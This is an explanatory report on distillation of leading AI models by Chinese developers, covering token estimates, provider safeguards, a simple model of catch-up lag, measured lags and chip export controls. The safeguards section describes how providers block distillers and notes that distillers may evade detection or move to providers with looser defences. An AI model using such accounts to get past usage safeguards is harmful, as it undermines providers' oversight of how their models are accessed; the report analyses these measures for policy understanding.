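The models distilled from R1 trained on an average of about 5,400 tokens per example, including full reasoning traces. Without the trace, an ordinary answer may have only several hundred tokens. In agent tasks, the customer's software often sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every step, so an exchange can involve tens of thousands of tokens even if the model writes only a short command. Counting the text the model reads would therefore count the same passages many times.

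The share kept for training is just as uncertain. Developers throw out wrong, repetitive and badly written answers. Some exchanges may have had another purpose. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude for its own software development. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests on to Claude over ten days. Moonshot could have saved the answers for training, but it might only have wanted to serve its customers.

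The next table applies three sets of assumptions to Anthropic's counts. They are illustrations, not estimates of what the developers actually collected.

| Reported campaign | 500 tokens each, 10% kept | 2,000 tokens each, 50% kept | 10,000 tokens each, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 7.5 million | 150 million | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot, February disclosure | 170 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
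| All three labs, February disclosure | 800 million | 16 billion | 160 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 7.6 billion | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |

Alibaba's reported campaign would have produced more text than the R1 training set under all three sets of assumptions, and would need only 28 usable tokens per exchange to match it. The exchanges in DeepSeek's February count would hold less text than the R1 set under all three, and would need nearly 29,000 usable tokens each to match it. The three labs together would need about 270 per exchange, so whether their exchanges held as much text as the R1 set depends on how much the labs discarded.

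The right-hand column is probably too high for Alibaba. The American agencies spoke of billions of tokens from six developers over almost two years, and they would probably not have said "billions" if Alibaba alone had collected over a trillion in three months. Either the average answer was much shorter than 10,000 tokens or the agencies counted much less of the traffic than Anthropic did.

A small campaign could still be valuable. R1's reasoning training began with only a few thousand examples. Anthropic says some developers use Claude to create tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and 150,000 exchanges would be more than enough for that. When Claude grades a student model's answers, the useful output may be a single number, so token counts are a poor guide to the value of such uses.

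Generating the teacher's text takes little compute compared with training a leading model. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating 100 billion tokens takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the text would cost $1.5 million, plus the charge for input tokens.

The agencies claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a data set as large as the one used to train R1's students would cost about $65,000, which would barely change the total. A much larger one could add millions. But if DeepSeek did depend on American models, the main omission would be the cost of developing those models. Nobody has measured the separate amount that DeepSeek would have had to spend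 to reach the same ability without them.

### What the developers gained

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Scale indicates how much effort the companies put into collecting outputs, but doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result. A developer might collect billions of tokens and discard most of them, or find that a weaker teacher works better. It might also have reached a similar result with an open model or more reinforcement learning.

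An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores don't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation, so the scores can't show which account is right.

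The MiniMax campaign is the closest to a complete case because Anthropic observed it from data collection to the model's release. Even so, Anthropic saw only the requests and the released model. MiniMax could measure how much Claude's outputs helped by training the same model again without them, but an outsider would need MiniMax's base model and training data to do the same.

A model from another company calling itself Claude is weak evidence that its developer deliberately distilled Claude. The model may have learned the name in pre-training, from the many conversations on the web in which Claude gives it, or in fine-tuning, from a public dataset that someone else made with Claude. A developer that deliberately distils Claude can also remove the name with a simple text filter, so a model that never mentions Claude might have learned far more from it than one that does.

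Similar writing styles don't prove that a developer trained on a rival's model, since both developers may have used the same public text. They can be a reason to investigate, but records of requests to the rival's model that match the developer's training data would be much better evidence.

### The effect of safeguards

Providers try to prevent unauthorised distillation by checking customers' identities, watching for unusual use, banning accounts and showing less of the model's reasoning. The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, or sending their requests to weaker models without telling them. Either measure could make the collected text less useful, but a legitimate customer who looks suspicious might also get worse answers without knowing why.

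In October Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%. It also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. Anthropic reported that the safeguards required some developers to update their software, and that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

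The reduction is large, but the remaining collection could still be substantial. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would be left, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three labs in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can also measure only the collection it detects, so if some distillers learned to avoid detection, the measured amount would fall by more than the true amount.

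Distillers can also switch to another provider. The Information reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models, an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its unnamed sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that neither developer nor OpenAI had confirmed the report, and that no public technical records support it.

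If the report is right, Anthropic's figures overstate how much its safeguards reduced distillation overall, because some of the collection continued elsewhere. Measuring the overall effect would require comparable counts from several providers over the same period. OpenAI says it has tightened its protections and shared its findings with other companies, which might make switching providers harder. Better protection of closed models wouldn't stop developers from distilling models with published weights.

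## How distillation changes the time needed to catch up

Distillation could shorten the catch-up lag, the time between the first model at a given level of ability and a follower's model at that level. The argument has four steps:

1. Followers have less compute than leaders.
2. A teacher reduces the compute a follower needs to reach a given level.
3. Leaders benefit less, because nobody has a teacher for a level that no model has reached.
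4. Followers therefore reach each level sooner after the leaders do.

How many months this is worth depends on several quantities that researchers know only roughly.

### Which efficiency gains favour followers

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI. The gap in training compute was similar. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the level the other trend had already reached, which implies a gap of roughly eightfold (2.9²).

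Cheaper training doesn't necessarily help a follower catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer train a better model for the same money. In the paper's example, a company with a large budget gains a new ability first, a company with a moderate budget gains it later, and an individual gains it last. By then the large company has moved well beyond it.

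That example assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, and in April 2026 Epoch AI examined which gains do this. Followers can invent better methods, but leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Each group can also copy the other's methods, and leaders can do so more easily when followers publish their models. Distillation favours followers most because they have stronger models to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

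Leaders also gain from distillation. They use large models to train smaller ones, as Meta did with Behemoth and Maverick, and they can merge specialist models. The follower's net advantage is its own saving divided by the leader's. If distillation cuts the follower's compute by a factor of 3 and the leader's by a factor of 1.5, the net advantage is a factor of 2.

### A simple model of the lag

The model in this section is this reference's own arithmetic. It shows how the inputs interact and doesn't forecast any company's progress.

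Suppose a leader reaches some level of ability with C FLOP of training, at a time when a follower can afford only C/G. The follower's compute grows g-fold a year, so after t years it can afford C × g^t / G. Meanwhile, better methods cut the compute needed for that level r-fold a year, and a teacher cuts it by a further factor of m. The follower then needs C / (m × r^t). It can afford the training run when the two amounts are equal, which gives

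lag in years = ln(G/m) / ln(r × g)

With G = 10, r = 3 and g = 3, the lag is 12.6 months without a teacher and 6.6 months with a teacher that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three. The evidence on broad abilities fits a twofold saving about as well, which gives a lag of 8.8 months. The table shows the lag in months as each input is changed separately.

| Inputs | No teacher (m = 1) | Twofold saving (m = 2) | Threefold saving (m = 3) |
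|---|---|---|---|
| G = 10, r = 3, g = 3 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Larger compute gap, G = 30 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Faster progress in methods, r = 6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Much faster progress, r = 20 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| No growth in the follower's compute, g = 1 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 13.2 |

Distilling from a teacher shortens the catch-up time by ln(m) / ln(r × g) years, whatever the size of the compute gap. A threefold compute saving cuts six months whether the gap is tenfold or thirtyfold. It cuts only about three months when methods improve twentyfold a year, because the follower would soon have caught up anyway. The same saving cuts a full year if the follower's compute isn't growing.

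Faster progress in methods shortens the lag but doesn't reduce the leader's advantage at any one moment. Both developers use the better methods, so r cancels out when their models are compared on the same day, and the leader's effective advantage in compute remains G/m. Pilz and colleagues make this point about the performance effect.

A fixed saving also loses its value over time if the compute gap widens. At annual growth factors of 4.8 and 2.9, the gap would grow by a factor of 1.66 a year and cancel a threefold saving in just over two years. But those rates come from old data, and in April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much.

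The formula gives the time until the follower has enough compute for the training run, and does not include the run itself. If the run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes in one example, the lag with a threefold saving rises from 6.6 to 9.6 months. The follower also has to wait for the leader to release the teacher and then collect its outputs. Both can happen while the follower's compute is still growing, so they matter most when the formula gives a very short lag. With a tenfold saving the formula gives zero, which is impossible if the follower still has to collect outputs and train on them. But if the follower has already pre-trained its model, it may need only the last stage of training, which can be short.

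### How fast the compute requirement falls

The value of r is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

ability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's increase therefore lets a developer reach the same ability with about six times less compute (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

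The result depends heavily on which models are used to estimate k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall in compute, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, k ranges from 1 to 50 across the three families. Assuming a tenfold gap, threefold compute growth and no teacher, the lag formula gives 25 months when k is 1 and less than 6 months when k is 50.

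Another method doesn't use k. For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those records. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues used this method and got yearly reductions in training compute of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they considered the method quite unreliable. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found a median reduction of 16 times a year and a weighted mean of nearly 60.

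The higher figures probably overstate progress. The first model at a given level may have used compute wastefully, which would make later progress look faster than it was. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in that data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute about a week later, too soon for training to have become ten times more efficient. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted mean from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and later models more often reason at length, which shifts compute from training to use.

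The analyst and a leading critic still made similar forecasts. For a level that one of DeepSeek's models reached in September 2025, the analyst expected the compute requirement to fall about twentyfold over the next year, and the critic expected about thirteenfold.

If r is estimated from distilled models, using it in the formula together with m counts distillation twice. For example, if better methods cut the compute requirement threefold in a year and a teacher cuts it threefold again, comparing a model trained without a teacher with a student released a year later would show a ninefold fall. Using r = 9 and m = 3 gives a lag of 4.4 months, while the correct value, r = 3, gives 6.6 months. The error is larger when the models are released closer together, because the one-time saving from distillation is then treated as an even faster yearly rate.

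To avoid this, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered it slightly, from about six to about five. But the two estimates have overlapping error ranges and use different sets of model families, so the small difference doesn't show that distillation has little effect. The researchers also couldn't be sure they had removed every distilled model. They suggest that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

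A forecaster who cares only about the total lag can use an r that includes distillation and set m to 1. With r = 20, this gives 6.7 months. But this method can't show what would happen if followers lost access to their teachers.

Comparing individual models raises the same difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 score almost the same on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. R1 came out three months later and used about an eighth as much training compute (an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 3.3 × 10²⁵). If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score sixfold a year, three months would account for a factor of about 1.6. The remaining factor of about five could reflect distillation, DeepSeek's own engineering, inefficiency in Claude's training or errors in the estimates.

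### What the measured lags show

Most published measurements of catch-up time compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. They are only a rough guide to how quickly followers in general catch up, although many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies with less compute than the American leaders.

Epoch AI uses the ECI for its main comparison and summarises its results on narrower tests in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are mostly unpublished. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index. Two government bodies also test models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)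 gives results on hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Test | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best models up to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| ECI | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Nine public benchmarks | Best models in 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
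| Eight private benchmarks | Best models in 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| CAISI's test suite | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Cyber tasks | Best models through most of 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Best models, September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |

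Open models tend to be further behind on private and newer tests. The WeirdML team suggests that their developers either don't remove all benchmark questions from the training data or train too closely to the public tests. Distillation could widen this gap, because Epoch AI thinks that distilled models may be more likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. But some of the longer lag may come from the testing itself, because testers often protect private questions by running Chinese open models through other companies, whose software may slightly reduce the models' scores.

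The trend also depends on the test. The WeirdML team found that the gap on both private and public benchmarks was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed. Both results could be right if followers are improving faster in cyber skills than in other areas.

Even on a single index, the gap can look different in months than in points. Epoch AI puts the average lag in 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points, and says that 8 points is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The lag in months is the time since a closed model reached the open model's score, while the lag in points is the open model's distance from the newest closed models. yaroslavvb makes the same distinction. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching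 GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

The errors are also large compared with the lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, with an error range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

All these figures measure past lags. R1, for example, matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. The lag behind today's best closed model can't be measured until followers match it. If the frontier has recently sped up, or leaders have made their models harder to copy, followers could take longer to catch up than the latest measured lag suggests.

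The choice of test can greatly change the conclusion, as it did for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models, at 40% lower cost. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, agreed that its benchmark scores were exceptionally strong, but found it brittle in ways that suggested tuning to the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but later joint government tests by AISI and CAISI also found a large weakness. On offensive cyber tasks, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

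The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reports those results, suggests in its headline that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, because a student model can learn little about writing working exploits from a teacher model that refuses to write them. But Moonshot's other training choices could also cause a weakness in one area, so it isn't good evidence that the company relied on distillation.

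The measured lags can't show how much time distillation saves. In the simple model, a lag of about 6.7 months fits either a threefold compute saving with methods improving threefold a year, or no saving with methods improving twentyfold a year. Followers also caught up quickly in some cases where there was no chatbot to distil. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, with little public information about AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute.

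### Whether a teacher also saves research

The lag formula compares training runs, but developers also need compute to find out which training methods work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divide their research and development compute. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai use documents from the two companies' stock market listings.

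| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If distillation saves compute only on the final run, a threefold saving there would cut total R&D compute spending by only about 6% at OpenAI's ratio, 8% at Z.ai's and 15% at MiniMax's. So a follower with a tenth of the leader's total compute would still have most of its disadvantage.

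On the other hand, a follower that could skip all the research and do only the final run would spend about a tenth as much as a leader with OpenAI's ratio. A teacher can replace some experiments because its outputs show what good training examples look like, and it can write practice tasks that the follower would otherwise have to design. Followers can also avoid some research by reading papers, hiring staff from rivals or just learning that a new method works.

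If followers skipped much of their research, final training runs should account for a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends on one uncertain estimate, for its video model Hailuo 02. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this figure is too low because some of the remaining research spending was also for Hailuo.

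Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error ranges. The share of spending that goes to final runs is also an ambiguous sign of distillation. Skipping experiments raises that share and using a teacher to shorten the final run lowers it, so a company that did both might have the same share as one that did neither. The figures do show that MiniMax and Z.ai still had to pay for a great deal besides final training runs. However, they measure money, not FLOP, and research often uses chips less efficiently than a final run, so research may make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

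### Withheld models and open-weight teachers

Leaders could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. The simple model suggests that a short delay in wider release would do little to slow followers. With a tenfold gap and a threefold saving, a follower needs 6.6 months to get enough compute for the training run, so a six-month delay in the teacher's release matters little. A delay of more than 12.6 months removes the whole benefit, because by then the follower has enough compute to reach the same level without a teacher. Short delays would matter more to a follower that already has enough compute and lacks only the teacher's examples.

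Withholding a model also costs its owner revenue. A leader could avoid some of that loss by distilling the withheld model into a smaller one and selling access to the smaller model. Followers would then have a weaker teacher, though a weaker teacher is often good enough to pass on established skills.

Open-weight models can partly replace closed teachers, and nobody can cut off access to weights already downloaded. But the first open-weight model at a given level can't have been trained on the outputs of another open-weight model at that level, so its developer needs a closed teacher, a weaker open one or its own research. Open teachers therefore mainly help developers who are further behind. If the best open model is four to eight months behind the frontier and another developer needs three months to train on its outputs, that developer would be seven to eleven months behind.

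Some developers don't need to distil, because they can run or adapt an open model. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights lets others avoid the cost of training. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

Distilling from open-weight models depends on developers continuing to release strong ones. Baidu began releasing open weights after DeepSeek-R1's success, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed. Meta has alternated between open and closed releases. If the strongest followers stopped publishing their weights, developers behind them would have to rely more on distilling from closed models.

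Followers can also make progress without a stronger teacher in areas where a program can check answers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, expects open models to stay close to the frontier in coding because developers can use public code and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. More generally, it expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" as closed models make new kinds of valuable work possible.

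### Can a follower overtake?

Epoch AI argues that distillation and copying mainly help followers catch up, and that followers need better methods of their own to overtake the leader. Once a follower matches the leader, the leader's model no longer offers much help with improving further. The follower then needs its own research and reinforcement learning, and it still has less compute than the leader for both.

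A follower could still overtake the leader. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, and a follower could combine lessons from several companies' models. Catching up also helps a follower benefit from its own discoveries. A shortage of compute may encourage it to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. A leader might avoid such ideas because a failed training run would cost it much more. DeepSeek, for instance, developed widely noted methods for attention and reinforcement learning.

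But one such method would have to make up for the whole remaining compute gap. Epoch AI cites reasoning models as a rare example of an innovation that might be large enough, and OpenAI introduced those. Other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A follower that made a similar discovery might lead for only a short time before companies with more compute copied it.

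AI systems that help with research could make overtaking harder. Leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter more over the next few years. In the simple model, leaders' methods would then improve faster than r, and the effective gap would widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Overtaking matters less for abilities with a natural ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once leaders are near the ceiling, further efficiency gains help them little but still help followers, so the gap closes. Reaching the ceiling may be enough for a follower that wants only a particular skill.

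### How far distillation offsets chip export controls

American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. In the simple model, these controls increase the compute gap G or slow the follower's compute growth g. If they widened the gap from 10 to 30, the lag without a teacher would rise from 12.6 to 18.6 months. A threefold compute saving from distillation would bring it back to 12.6 months, cancelling the effect of the controls on that training run.

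Distillation wouldn't cancel the other effects of chip controls. Companies need chips for experiments and reinforcement learning as well as for serving customers. Even with small distilled models, a company needs many chips to serve a lot of people or give them long answers. If the controls slow growth year after year, a fixed saving from distillation also offsets a smaller share of the gap each year.

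Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The longer term is less certain, since Chinese companies could get more compute by renting chips abroad, smuggling them or buying better domestic ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening.

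The effect of chip controls also depends on access to teachers. With a thirtyfold compute gap, losing a teacher that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three would add six months to the lag, as much as the controls added in the example. Followers could recover part of that time by using open-weight teachers or switching to closed models with weaker protection.
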